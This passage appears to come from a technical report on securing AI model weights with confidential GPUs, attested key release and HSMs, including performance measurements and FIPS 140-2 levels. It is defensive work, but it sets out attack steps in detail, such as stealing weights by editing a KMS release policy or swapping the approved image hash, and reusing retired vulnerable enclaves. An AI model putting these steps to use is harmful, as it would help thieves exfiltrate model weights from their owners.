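Blackwell also lets several customers share one set of NVLink switches, which the operator's software configures. Yin and Wang found that a customer could check the health of the links but couldn't get signed evidence of which software controlled the switches or how it routed the traffic. Encryption should limit what misrouted traffic reveals, but the owner still has to trust the operator about the routing.

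NVIDIA is extending the confidential mode to its next GPU generation, Rubin. On its *Confidential AI Solutions* page, NVIDIA claims that the Vera Rubin NVL72 system protects a whole rack at nearly the speed of unencrypted operation.

### Why the CPU and GPU reports belong together

Each GPU has an identity key that NVIDIA burns into the chip during manufacture. When it starts, the GPU combines a secret in the chip with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, and uses the identity key to vouch for it. The attestation key signs the GPU's report. Gu and colleagues give the chain of signatures, which is longer than AMD's:

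NVIDIA root key → GPU model → provisioner → identity key → attestation key → report

The report contains up to 64 measurements of firmware and settings, which the verifier compares with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each driver and firmware version. The verifier also checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. The owner therefore relies on NVIDIA for the chip, the reference values and the revocation information.

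If the key service checked only the CPU's report, the operator could start the approved image and attach a GPU with confidential mode off. Unless the approved program did its own check of the GPU, the weights would end up in memory that the operator can read. If the service checked only the GPU's report, the operator could attach a genuine confidential GPU to an ordinary virtual machine and copy the weights before they reached the GPU. The virtual machine also holds the session keys and controls the GPU's settings, so an attacker who takes it over gets past the GPU's protection.

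The two reports must also describe the same machine. Otherwise the operator could pair a report from the approved virtual machine with one from a confidential GPU in another server. To guard against this, the measured software in the virtual machine can collect the GPU's report itself. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) does this with a kernel module, and its key service receives both reports before it releases anything. NVIDIA's own attestation service also checks the CPU and GPU evidence as one signed bundle.

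Schambach and colleagues found that the double check took an average of 1.16 seconds over 100 attempts with an Intel CPU and an H200. They ran the verifier on the same server and skipped one signature check because their CPU was a pre-production model, so a real deployment would probably take a little longer. The machine normally runs the double check once, at start-up.

Two correct reports don't stop an administrator with login access to the virtual machine from reading its data. Schambach and colleagues point out that administrators of Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, can do this by opening a command line inside a confidential virtual machine. Their system therefore releases keys only to an application that has passed its own attestation, and it disables memory dumps.

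### What outsiders have been able to check

NVIDIA publishes little about how its confidential mode works internally. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, released an analysis in July 2025. They attached one H100 to an AMD confidential virtual machine, modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record the data passing between them, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They found six data paths and looked for leaks on each.

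The driver encrypts control commands but leaves their headers in plaintext. The operator can find these headers by scanning memory, because the table that lists their locations starts with its own address. The operator can then follow what the driver is doing, and might be able to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands by changing the pointers in the headers. In a test of 4,394 small transfers on a different path, those of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so timing can reveal a transfer's size.

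The path for wiping memory matters more for weights. The driver signs its commands to erase memory, so the operator can't alter them, but the completion signal has no protection. An operator who forged it might cause the driver to proceed as if the GPU had already erased old data. The other two paths that Gu and colleagues could inspect leaked some details, such as queue positions, which they considered low risk or hard to exploit. They did not report recovering any weights, and they disclosed all their findings to NVIDIA.

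The researchers couldn't inspect the sixth path, which carries the weights, because it runs through closed-source parts of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs. They saw CUDA request the copy engines' keys, but they call their account of how it uses those keys "reasoned speculation" and rate the path's security as unknown.

Later speed tests indirectly but strongly suggest that NVIDIA's software encrypts bulk data. Asad and Grunseid moved 8.25 GiB of data from a GPU to a virtual machine and counted 17,505 calls to the decryption function, which processed 8.44 GiB in total. When Yin and Wang switched off the CPU's hardware support for AES, transfers between the CPU and GPU slowed from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s. These results can't rule out a leak elsewhere in the closed code. Gu and colleagues' analysis covers only a single H100, not Blackwell or its encrypted NVLink.

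### How much speed the owner gives up

Published measurements of the slowdown range from about 1% to more than 60%, mostly because the software and the workloads differ.

| Test | GPU | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, unmodified software | One B200 | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| NVIDIA, tuned software | B300 | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–7.5% |
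| Yin and Wang | B300 | Several | 13–27% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | 35.0–62.8% |

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran every test with confidential mode on and off, using the same server and disks. Their main model, MiniMax-M2.7, has 229 billion parameters and uses 6 billion of them for each token. They first ran it on eight GPUs with 32 requests at a time, prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048 tokens. Confidential mode reduced median throughput by 3.6%, from 2,586 to 2,493 tokens per second. The loss was 2.8% in a second session and 1.5% on four GPUs. When they varied the load from 1 to 128 requests, the loss rose from nothing measurable to 5.4%, though these were single runs that could be off by about two percentage points.

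Users would hardly notice the delay in a well-tuned system. On one B200 handling 64 requests with Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, the average wait for the first token rose from 1,421 to 1,454 milliseconds, and the time for each later token rose from 21.81 to 22.17 milliseconds.

The loss of up to 39% came from an unmodified version of SGLang, a program for serving language models. SGLang normally copies each finished token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode this copy holds up the program, so the GPU sits idle. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread and applied some other patches, after which a 72-billion-parameter model lost less than 1% in most tests. That model is nine times as large as the one that lost 39%, so a fixed delay would slow it proportionally less anyway. But they also report a single-GPU test in which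 the new thread cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching normal speed.

Yin and Wang's results on the B300 support this explanation. In one test with vLLM, another serving program, they recovered 57% of the lost speed by turning off the option that overlaps copying with computation. Most of their figures come from single runs, so the rough size of the effect is more reliable than the exact percentages.

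NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance. Its own results for Qwen3.5-397B range from 92.5% to 99%, depending on the load and prompt length. NVIDIA used patched software and tested 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. Its results table covers throughput and time per token, but not the wait before the first token.

Yin and Wang cite earlier studies which found that the model's calculations ran within a few per cent of normal speed on the older Hopper GPUs. Moving data was already slow, and Yin and Wang argue that this delay has a relatively larger effect on Blackwell because the faster GPU spends less time calculating. But confidential mode could also slow small jobs considerably on Hopper. Schambach and colleagues served a small model on an H200 with software from early 2025, using prompts and answers of only 128 tokens. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 62.8% with one request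 at a time and by 35.0% with 64.

### Why small jobs lose more

The GPU does its multiplications at nearly full speed in confidential mode. The extra time goes into giving it work and moving data. A CPU submits work to a GPU in small units called kernels, and Asad and Grunseid found that each submission took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode instead of 3.45, because the command has to travel over an encrypted channel. They give a simple rule for the delay in generating one token for every request in the batch:

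added time = number of submissions × about 12 microseconds

For a 9-billion-parameter model in vLLM with eight requests, each step needed about 185 submissions and took 6.79 milliseconds instead of 4.51, or 50% longer. If a bigger model or a larger batch made the normal step last 15 milliseconds, the same 2.28-millisecond delay would add only 15%.

The rule is closer to a minimum than an exact prediction. In Asad and Grunseid's own artificial test, 181 submissions should have added about 2.2 milliseconds to a step, but they added 3.7. With eight GPUs in one confidential group, each submission also added more time, about 31 microseconds. The most effective remedy is a CUDA graph, NVIDIA's term for a sequence of submissions that is recorded in advance and started with one command. In the artificial test, this reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

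Encrypting NVLink traffic causes a performance loss that larger batches don't remove. More requests mean more data between the GPUs, which is probably why the loss NVIDIA measured with 1,024-token prompts grew from 2.0% at 4 requests to 7.5% at 128. The GPUs use these links most heavily while reading the prompt, so the loss is greater when answers are short and reading the prompt is a larger share of the work. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 14.4% with 256-token answers and 1.1% with 2,048-token answers.

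### Loading a terabyte

PCIe transfers slow down much more than the model itself. On the B300, Yin and Wang measured 11.26 GB/s to the GPU in confidential mode, down from 55.48 GB/s with that mode off. Asad and Grunseid report about 10 GB/s in one test on a B200 and 3.5 GB/s in another, without explaining the difference. They did not time loading a whole model.

Split across eight GPUs, our model's weights come to 125 GB per GPU. Loading all eight GPUs at once takes 12.5 seconds at 10 GB/s each, or about 36 seconds at 3.5 GB/s. Loading them one after another would take between 100 and 286 seconds. The total is likely to be longer, because the virtual machine must also read the encrypted pieces from disk and decrypt them with the data key. A single CPU core would need about 72 seconds to decrypt all the weights at the 13.9 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid measured, so the program should spread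 the work over many cores.

Poor loading software can make this far slower. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, an open model of about 120 billion parameters, with the default loader. A loader that opened several encrypted channels to the GPU in parallel took 8.4 seconds.

An owner who loads the weights once and serves the model for weeks can ignore these delays. They matter when a system keeps moving data during use, for example when the model doesn't fit in GPU memory and the program must repeatedly fetch parts of it from the CPU. Many serving programs also move the KV cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier parts of a conversation, out of the GPU and back. In Yin and Wang's tests, confidential mode more than doubled the time to restore this cache. They therefore advise keeping as much data as possible on the GPU, as do Asad and Grunseid.

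## Who holds the key, and who can change the rule for releasing it?

The release policy is often the easiest part of the system to attack. An administrator can usually edit it in seconds, so a thief who takes over that administrator's account can get the data key without breaking into the HSM or forging an attestation report. The damage one stolen account can do depends on where the key service runs and who may change its policy.

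### Three places for the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places where the key service could run:

| Place | Risk it removes | Risk it adds |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's key service, in the model owner's account | Mistakes in a key service that the owner builds itself | Anyone who takes over the account or the cloud company can decrypt the weights |
| The owner's own system, on a machine it controls | Policy edits from a stolen cloud account | Requests cross an outside network, and the owner must store keys and check attestation correctly |
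| An extra service inside the TEE | Requests over an outside network, and a key that leaves the TEE | The owner still has to build the service, and the TEE may have no lasting storage for the key |

The cloud company's service is the most convenient because it comes with HSMs and often with ready-made attestation checks. But in our example, the cloud company may also be the operator. It would then store both the encrypted weights and the wrapping key, and only its own software rules would stop it from using the key to unlock the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this breaks the assurance that the operator can't get at the weights. This arrangement may be acceptable if the owner mainly fears outside thieves, but not if the owner sees the cloud company as a possible thief.

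If the owner runs the key service itself, neither the operator nor an intruder in the cloud account can change the release policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this eliminates the risk of malicious policy edits. That seems too strong, because a thief could still steal the account of the person who administers the policy for the owner.

In the third option, the TEE generates the key and never releases it. RAND, a US research institute, requires this for the models most worth stealing. Some TEEs have nowhere to store a secret when they shut down, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest leaving one TEE running permanently with the key in its encrypted memory. If that machine lost power and no other TEE had the key, nobody could decrypt the weights again. A single bug in the TEE could also expose both the weights and the key that protects them in storage.

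### Unwrapping a key or exporting it

In AWS's design, the machine sends the wrapped data key with its attestation report. The HSM unwraps the data key and keeps the wrapping key, and AWS encrypts the data key to the public key in the report. The service accepts reports from Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated environments on Amazon's servers, and AWS has extended similar checks to whole virtual servers through a feature called NitroTPM.

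The plaintext data key may still pass through AWS's software on its way to the machine. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026), a guide from the security company Trail of Bits, says AWS probably encrypts the data key to the machine's public key outside the HSM. If so, an AWS insider could in theory see the data key. Trail of Bits infers this from outside AWS, and AWS may have further safeguards around that step.

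In Microsoft's secure key release, the HSM exports the protected key itself, which must be HSM-backed and exportable. Microsoft's example uses an RSA key pair. For our model, the TEE would use the pair's private key to unwrap the 32-byte data key. The HSM's protection and certificate don't cover the exported copy.

For a single model, the two designs give similar protection, since the TEE ends up with the data key either way. They differ more if the owner uses one wrapping key for ten models. In Microsoft's design, an attacker who took over a TEE that had received the exported wrapping key could unwrap all ten data keys without contacting the vault again. In AWS's design, the attacker would have to send a separate request for each data key, and AWS would log these requests and the owner could block them. An owner using Microsoft's design can avoid most of this risk by creating a separate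 wrapping key for each model.

Google's Confidential Space also ties key release to attestation. Practical CoCo's *Key Release*, an online guide to confidential computing, groups all three companies' services together because the provider checks the attestation in each. The guide considers this reasonable if the owner trusts the provider, but insufficient if the owner thinks the provider might act against them, since the owner can't inspect the code that decides whether to release the key.

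### Reading a release policy

The following policy, adapted from AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves*, would allow one approved program to unwrap our data key:

```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/model-server"},
  "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
      "kms:RecipientAttestation:ImageSha384": "9fed...7f99"
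    }
  }
}
```

- "Effect" makes this a grant of permission. AWS refuses any request that no policy allows.
- "Principal" names who may ask. The caller needs the credentials of a role called model-server in the owner's account.
- "Action" limits the caller to decryption, which here means unwrapping the data key.
- "Resource" is the key to which the owner attaches the policy.
- "Condition" requires an attestation report with exactly this hash of the program image. The full hash has 96 hexadecimal characters.

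A thief who steals only the model-server credentials gets nothing from an ordinary computer, because AWS refuses a request without a valid attestation report.

This protection fails if another statement in the same policy allows decryption without the attestation condition. According to AWS's *Default key policy*, when an owner creates a key through the API without supplying a policy, AWS adds a statement giving the owner's account full access to the key. The account's administrators can then grant that access to any user or role.

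Trail of Bits gives an example of a policy that combines this default with an attestation rule like the one above. Any role that an administrator has allowed to use the key can decrypt without attestation, even though the policy appears to limit the key to the approved program. The owner can fix this by naming a specific administrator instead of the whole account, or by adding a statement that denies access to everyone else. Prowler, a tool that scans cloud accounts for security mistakes, flags such policies.

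*AWS KMS Policy for TEE Auto-Unseal*, documentation from the Containment Chamber project, adds a policy statement that explicitly denies decryption without attestation. In AWS, an explicit denial overrides any permission granted elsewhere. The project leaves encryption out of the denial because AWS can't check attestation on encryption requests. An attacker who can only encrypt can't read the weights, but Trail of Bits shows that they could wrap their own data key and trick the TEE into accepting data they chose. The owner should therefore withdraw permission to encrypt once the model is ready to deploy.

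### Stealing the weights with a policy edit

Suppose the owner of our trillion-parameter model uses the cloud company's key service, and a thief gets into the account of one of the owner's cloud administrators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how such a theft would work on AWS, and for our model it would go like this:

1. The thief finds the encrypted weights in cloud storage and copies the 15 pieces and the wrapped data key.
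2. The wrapped data key contains a reference to its wrapping key, so the thief knows which policy to change.
3. The thief adds their own account to that policy, without an attestation condition.
4. The thief sends the wrapped data key to the key service. The HSM unwraps it, and the service returns the 32 bytes.
5. The thief decrypts the weights on a computer of their own.

The HSM works correctly throughout and never reveals the wrapping key. Attestation doesn't help either, because the thief has removed the requirement for it. AWS lets owners appoint key administrators who can manage a key but not decrypt with it. However, AWS warns that these administrators can give themselves more permissions by changing the policy.

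The thief could also keep the attestation condition and replace the approved hash with the hash of a program that copies out the weights. Every later key release would then come with a genuine attestation report. This change is harder to notice because the policy still looks strict to anyone who doesn't know which hash to expect.

The same attack could work on Azure. The release policy in Microsoft's sample response sets "immutable": false, so anyone with permission to update the key could loosen the conditions for releasing it.

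### Making the policy harder to change

One defence is to lock the policy. On Azure, Microsoft's *KeyReleasePolicy interface* states that nobody can change a release policy once it is marked immutable. On AWS, the owner can add a statement that denies everyone permission to replace the policy. AWS normally rejects such a policy to keep owners from locking themselves out, but the owner can turn off this check.

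The AWS lock can be undone, because AWS Support can restore access to a key that nobody can manage. cloudonaut's *KMS Key Policy Privilege Escalation* lists the permissions an attacker would need to abuse this service. The attacker would delete every listed key administrator, change the account's contact details and ask AWS to reset the policy. A user in the forum thread *Unable to delete the KMS Customer managed keys* says that AWS phones the number on the account with a one-time code and checks that the key is inaccessible. An attacker who had changed the number might receive that call. This is still much harder than an ordinary policy edit, because the attacker needs very broad permissions and has to deceive a person at AWS.

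A locked policy also makes maintenance harder. If the policy names one image hash and that image turns out to have a flaw, the owner can't remove the hash and would have to create a new wrapping key with a new policy, wrap the data key with the new key and delete the old one. If the old wrapping key survived, an attacker with an old copy of the wrapped data key could still use the flawed image to unwrap it.

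The owner can avoid some of this work by approving a signature instead of a hash. AWS can release a key to any image signed with a particular certificate, so new versions can get the key without a policy change. But then anyone who steals the signing key can approve a malicious image. Practical CoCo ranks this method below exact hashes for that reason.

Requiring several people to cooperate is a more direct answer to the stolen account. Containment Chamber's *AWS Setup for Enclave* recommends dividing a master key among several AWS accounts run by different people or teams. It uses Shamir's secret sharing, a method that splits a secret into shares so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it. With three accounts, any two of which are enough, the owner would treat the data key as a number K, pick a random secret number a and compute:

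f(x) = K + a·x (mod p)

Here p is a prime number larger than any possible key. The three shares are f(1), f(2) and f(3). Two points determine a straight line, so any two shares give K. With the first two, for example:

K = 2·f(1) − f(2) (mod p)

One share gives no information about K, because every possible K fits that share for some value of a. Each account wraps its share under its own key, with its own attestation rule. The TEE presents its attestation report to all three accounts and needs shares from two of them. A thief who takes over one account and rewrites its policy gets only one share, which is useless by itself, and an outage in one account doesn't stop the model from loading.

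The protection depends on the accounts being separate in practice. If one person has administrator rights over all three, or one stolen laptop is logged in to two of them, a thief can still collect enough shares. AWS also runs all three key services, so an owner who distrusts AWS would need to place some shares elsewhere.

Smaller measures also help. Trail of Bits suggests requiring a second login factor for critical operations such as deleting a key, which would stop a thief who has only a password. AWS advises owners to check that only authorized people, or nobody at all, can replace a key's policy.

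### What logs and an offline key service can do

Logging can reveal a policy edit, but only afterwards. Graphlattice (2026), a company that publishes notes on cloud attacks, describes a case where the log showed someone adding an outside account to a key policy, followed by a steady stream of decryptions. The theft of our weights would be much harder to spot because the whole terabyte has one data key, so the log would show only one policy change and one decryption.

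The owner should therefore set an alarm on changes to the policy. AWS also records the image hash from each attested request, so the owner can check every release against the list of approved images, which would expose a thief who had swapped the hash. But a script can edit a policy and request a key within seconds, and a person is unlikely to respond to an alarm that quickly.

For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline by default and connecting it only when a machine has to decrypt the weights. This suits a model like ours, which a machine loads in minutes and may then serve for weeks. A thief would have to act during the short periods when the service is online, which is also when the owner is likely to be watching.

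An offline key service is less practical for a company that starts new machines whenever demand rises. If a server fails at night, somebody has to connect the service then, or the company has to automate the step and protect the automation. The stolen account must also be unable to turn the service on. AWS's standard permissions for key administrators include enabling a disabled key, so disabling the key would not stop the thief in our example.

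### Approving new images and withdrawing old ones

An owner who approves exact hashes has to add each new image's hash to the policy and remove the old one after the operator's machines have switched over. If the owner has split the key among several accounts, Containment Chamber recommends that each account's holder review the change independently, which multiplies the work but makes it harder to get a malicious image approved.

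Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect that a well-designed loading program could serve many models without frequent changes. The operating system and GPU drivers packaged with it will probably need security patches more often, and each patch changes the hash.

Owners are likely to put off removing the old hash because the system still works with it on the list. An attacker can then start the retired image and exploit its known flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. The attacker doesn't need to steal the image, since the operator has been running it and may have kept a copy.

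Approving images by signature makes this problem worse. The old image's signature remains valid, so the image continues to pass until the owner changes the certificate or adds another condition. An attacker could also start a signed image on a server they rent, where attacks on the hardware may be easier. Trail of Bits recommends adding restrictions on which roles and servers can request the key.

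Requiring minimum version numbers would be a simpler way to exclude old firmware. Microsoft's sample attestation token lists firmware version 8 and microcode version 115, so a policy could require those versions or later. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* includes the "greater or equal" comparison this would need, but Microsoft's walkthrough for confidential virtual machines says that only exact matches work. An owner should test whether the comparison works before relying on it.

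### Changing keys and surviving outages

Cloud services make it easy to rotate a wrapping key, which means replacing it with a new one for future use. Trail of Bits points out that AWS can still unwrap old data keys after a rotation. This keeps the encrypted weights readable, but it also means rotation doesn't lock out someone who has gained access to the wrapping key. The owner has to remove that person's access and, if they may have obtained the data key, re-encrypt the weights under a new data key. AWS has a command that moves a data key from one wrapping key to another without revealing it, but the command doesn't support attestation, so Trail of Bits advises against using it.

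Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend against protecting too many copies of a model with one key. Separate keys limit the damage from a leak less for weights than for customer records, because every copy of the weights is the same and a thief needs only one decrypted copy. Separate keys still let the owner cut off one data centre by disabling its key, without interrupting the others.

Old wrapping keys remain a danger as long as they exist. A thief may copy the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key today, then wait years for a chance to unwrap the data key, perhaps after someone edits the key-release policy. If the owner deletes the wrapping key first, the thief would have to break the encryption.

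But someone can also destroy the model by deleting its keys. If the owner has erased its unencrypted copy, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for the most dangerous models, losing the last wrapping key means losing the weights. AWS deletes keys only after a waiting period, and Trail of Bits recommends making it long enough for staff to notice and cancel a malicious deletion. Graphlattice recommends responding to an attack by restoring the original policy and disabling the key during the investigation, rather than deleting it.

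A temporary outage does less harm, because machines that have already loaded the model have the data key and the weights in memory and continue to run. Machines that restart can't load the model until the key service returns. AWS keys usually work in only one region, so a regional failure could block every restart. An owner can create keys that work in several regions, but it must then protect each copy and its policy equally well.

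### Why the owner cannot recall a released key

If a contract ends or the owner no longer trusts the operator, the owner can disable the wrapping key or remove the operator's machines from the policy. Neither step affects a machine that has already received the data key.

The owner could write the approved program so that it requests permission every hour and erases the weights if the answer is no. The operator couldn't remove this code without changing the image's hash, but it could block the network, so the program would also have to erase the weights when it got no answer. An outage of the key service lasting more than an hour would then shut down every machine running the model. The program would also need a clock that the operator can't set.

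Even this works only while the TEE is intact. If the operator has already extracted the data key or the weights, nothing the owner does to the key service will get them back.

### Dividing the roles between organisations

When a company runs another company's model on its own premises, several organisations share these tasks. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of a reference design for such deployments, assigns each party its own powers and limits:

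| Party | Controls | Should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, program image and conditions for release | Access to the customer's systems, stored data or operational logs |
| Customer | Who may use the model, and what happens to prompts and answers | Plaintext weights or model keys |
| Platform operator | Servers, firmware, storage and network | Plaintext weights, model keys or decrypted memory |
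| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Attestation and measurement tools | Model keys, unless it runs the key service |
| Key-release authority | Reference values, verifier policy and HSM settings | Administrator rights on the servers, by default |

The model provider decides which programs may receive the key, and the key-release authority enforces that decision. If the authority is separate from the platform operator, a thief who takes over the servers can't also approve a malicious image. But NVIDIA states that the design doesn't protect against a compromised key-release administrator. The owner can run the authority itself or give the role to an outside company. Either way, the authority needs the protections against policy edits described above.

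NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* also states that the key service must refuse to release a key if any evidence or reference value fails to match, log each release without recording the key, and require a fresh nonce from the verifier. According to Trail of Bits, AWS's service instead accepts attestation reports up to five minutes old and ignores their nonce field. An operator could therefore reuse a recent report, but the reply would still be encrypted to the original TEE's public key. NVIDIA accepts other designs that give equivalent protection, but whether a five-minute limit qualifies is debatable.

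Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard released by the confidential-computing company OPAQUE. It lets a model's builder set the conditions under which a customer's machines can decrypt the weights. A key broker sends the machine a single-use challenge and checks the CPU's attestation and, where required, the GPU's. If the machine passes, the broker encrypts the key so that only that machine can decrypt it. The builder can withdraw access later, but this can't recover weights that someone has already copied.

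The standard is still a developer preview. Its 91 tests, divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10, check whether the software follows the protocol. They use made-up certificates instead of ones from chip makers, and they skip the cryptographic check of GPU evidence. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary process, with a placeholder key. A builder whose software passes all 91 tests knows that the release logic works, but still has to test the machines that will run the model.

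OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers hosted by Microsoft and Google. These runs are better evidence that the protocol works on real hardware, though the evidence comes from the company. The broker still can't tell a genuine report from one forged with a stolen signing key.

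## What does a FIPS 140-2 Level 3 certificate test, and does it still count?

A FIPS 140-2 Level 3 certificate means that an accredited laboratory tested one exact version of a cryptographic device, which in our example is the HSM that holds the wrapping key. The laboratory checked that the device identifies each user, keeps plaintext keys off shared connections and protects its keys against someone who opens the casing. Under NIST's schedule, these certificates stopped counting for new US federal systems after 21 September 2026, though agencies may keep the devices in systems they already run. The standard is optional for private companies, so for most model owners a certificate matters mainly as evidence of what the laboratory tested.

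### Eleven areas and four levels

NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2001), the text of FIPS 140-2, sorts its requirements into eleven areas and four levels. A cryptographic module is the hardware, software or firmware that does the cryptography inside a defined boundary, such as a rack-mounted HSM, a smart card chip or a software library.

| Area | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
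|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module specification | Description of the module, its boundary and its approved algorithms | Same | Same | Same |
| Ports and interfaces | Description of every way in and out | Same | Separate path for plaintext secrets | Same as Level 3 |
| Roles, services and authentication | Separate roles, no login needed | Login by role or by identity | Login by identity | Same as Level 3 |
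| Finite state model | Description of every operating and error state | Same | Same | Same |
| Physical security | Production-grade parts | Locks or signs of tampering | Strong enclosure, key erasure when covers or doors open | Tamper detection on all sides, protection or testing for extreme temperature and voltage |
| Operational environment | One user at a time | Operating system evaluated at EAL2 | EAL3, plus a trusted path | EAL4, plus a trusted path |
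| Key management | People may carry keys in or out in plaintext | Same | Hand-carried keys must be encrypted or split | Same as Level 3 |
| Electromagnetic interference | Limits for business equipment | Same | Limits for home equipment | Same as Level 3 |
| Self-tests | Tests at power-up and during use | Same | Same | Same |
| Design assurance | Version control, secure installation | Secure delivery, functional specification | Code in a high-level language | Formal model of the design |
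| Mitigation of other attacks | Vendor's description only | Same | Same | Same |

An evaluation assurance level (EAL) is a grade in Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. FIPS 140-2's operating-system rules apply only if users can change or add software on the device, so they often don't apply to an HSM with fixed firmware.

Four of the eleven areas have the same requirements at every level. Level 3 is stricter than Level 2 in all of the other seven, while Level 4 is stricter than Level 3 in only three of them. Someone choosing an HSM for a wrapping key therefore gains the most by going from Level 2 to Level 3, unless an attacker can gain physical access to the device.

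NIST designed the requirements to protect against "cost-effective attacks" by hackers, organised crime and economic competitors, so that any attack would cost more than the attacker could gain. The standard's examples of sensitive data include million-dollar funds transfers. The weights of a leading model could be worth far more, so an attack too expensive to be worthwhile against most HSMs could be worthwhile against one that protects those weights.

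### What Level 3 requires of an HSM

At Level 2, the device only has to check that someone may act in a role, such as administrator, and several people can share one login. At Level 3, it must identify the individual and check that they may take that role. The owner can therefore withdraw one person's access without changing everyone's password.

The standard also limits guessing. One random attempt to log in must have less than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of success. All the attempts that fit into one minute must together have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance. A six-digit PIN just fails, because it has exactly a million possible values. A seven-digit PIN passes if the device accepts fewer than 100 guesses a minute, since:

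100 guesses / 10^7 possible PINs = 1 in 100,000

The user who logs in can also be a program, such as the software a cloud key service runs in front of its HSMs.

Level 3 also requires plaintext secrets to pass through a physically separate port, or through an interface that a trusted path (a protected channel between the user and the device) separates from the others. The user must enter them directly, for example over an attached cable, rather than through an ordinary server, where other software could copy them. At every level, the device must take two independent internal actions before it outputs a plaintext key, so that one error cannot release it.

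At every level, FIPS 140-2 requires encryption for keys that are moved automatically, for example over a network. If a person carries the keys, Level 3 requires them to be either encrypted or split into at least two parts. The device must authenticate the holder of each part separately, and someone who has all the parts but one must learn nothing about the key except its length. Shamir's secret sharing, which the owner could use to split the master key among three AWS accounts, meets that last condition. NIST treats a key encrypted with an unapproved algorithm as plaintext.

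Level 3 therefore lets a key leave the HSM. Microsoft's secure key release, in which the HSM exports an encrypted key, fits these rules. The rules cover the form in which the key leaves but not which machine receives it, which still depends on the release policy.

To meet the Level 3 enclosure rule, the vendor of an HSM that consists of many chips in its own box must either cover the circuits in hard, opaque resin or build an enclosure so strong that breaking in would probably wreck the device. If the box has doors or removable covers, opening one must immediately erase all plaintext keys, and the erasing circuit must keep working for as long as the device holds such keys. Ventilation holes need a right-angle bend or a similar obstruction to prevent anyone from inserting a probe undetected.

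These rules require less erasure than a buyer might expect. A device sealed in resin, with no doors, covers or maintenance access, doesn't need an erasing circuit. In a device with a cover, the circuit must react when someone opens the cover, but it doesn't have to react when someone drills through the side wall. Level 3 relies on the drilling to damage the device enough that it stops working.

### What only Level 4 adds

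A Level 4 device must also erase its keys if someone cuts, drills, grinds or dissolves the enclosure far enough to reach them. Its vendor surrounds the circuits with a tamper-detecting envelope, such as a flexible sheet with a winding electrical conductor.

Level 4 also covers extreme temperatures and voltages, which an attacker can use to make a chip malfunction and get past its defences. The vendor can design the device to shut down or erase its keys if its temperature or voltage leaves the normal range. Otherwise, the device must undergo tests, including at temperatures from −100 to +200 °C, to show that a failure would not compromise its security. NIST also requires the vendor to write a formal model of the design and an informal proof that the design matches the model.

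NIST describes Level 4 devices as useful in places without physical protection. If the HSM is in the model owner's guarded room, Level 3 may well be enough. But if it is in the operator's data centre and the owner does not trust the operator, Level 4 would be a better fit, because the guards work for the possible attacker.

### How a device gets its certificate

The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) issues the certificates. NIST runs it with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* page, the work has three stages:

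1. The vendor takes the device to an independent, accredited laboratory, along with its manuals and design documents.
2. The laboratory tests the device and gives it a separate rating in each area.
3. The CMVP reviews the laboratory's report, raises any questions and publishes the certificate.

The overall rating is the lowest of the area ratings, so a vendor can truthfully advertise Level 3 physical security on a device rated Level 2 overall. NIST's *Modules in Process List* (2026), which covers devices and software under review, includes an Apple key store marked "SL2/PHY3". This apparently means Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security.

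A buyer learns even less from the word "validated" alone. In November 2026, NIST had an active FIPS 140-3 Level 1 certificate for the Go programming language's cryptographic library. Because the library is software, the physical requirements don't apply to it. A key service that uses this library could call its cryptography validated even if it stored the wrapping key on an ordinary server.

### Reading one certificate

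The HSM behind AWS's key service received a FIPS 140-2 Level 3 certificate in May 2023. NIST's *Certificate #4523* (2023) has these main entries:

| Entry | Content | Meaning for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall level | 3 | The lowest rating in any area that applies |
| Exceptions | Mitigation of other attacks: N/A | No rating for defences such as those against power analysis |
| Hardware version | 3.0 | Other hardware is outside the certificate |
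| Firmware versions | 1.7.100, 1.7.102 and 1.7.103 | Other firmware is outside the certificate |
| Caveat | Valid when set up as Section 3 of the security policy specifies | A device with other settings is outside the certificate |
| Boundary | The secure chassis of the appliance | The key service's software outside the chassis doesn't count |
| Laboratory | Acumen Security | The company that tested the device |
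| Sunset date | 21 September 2026 | The last day of Active status |

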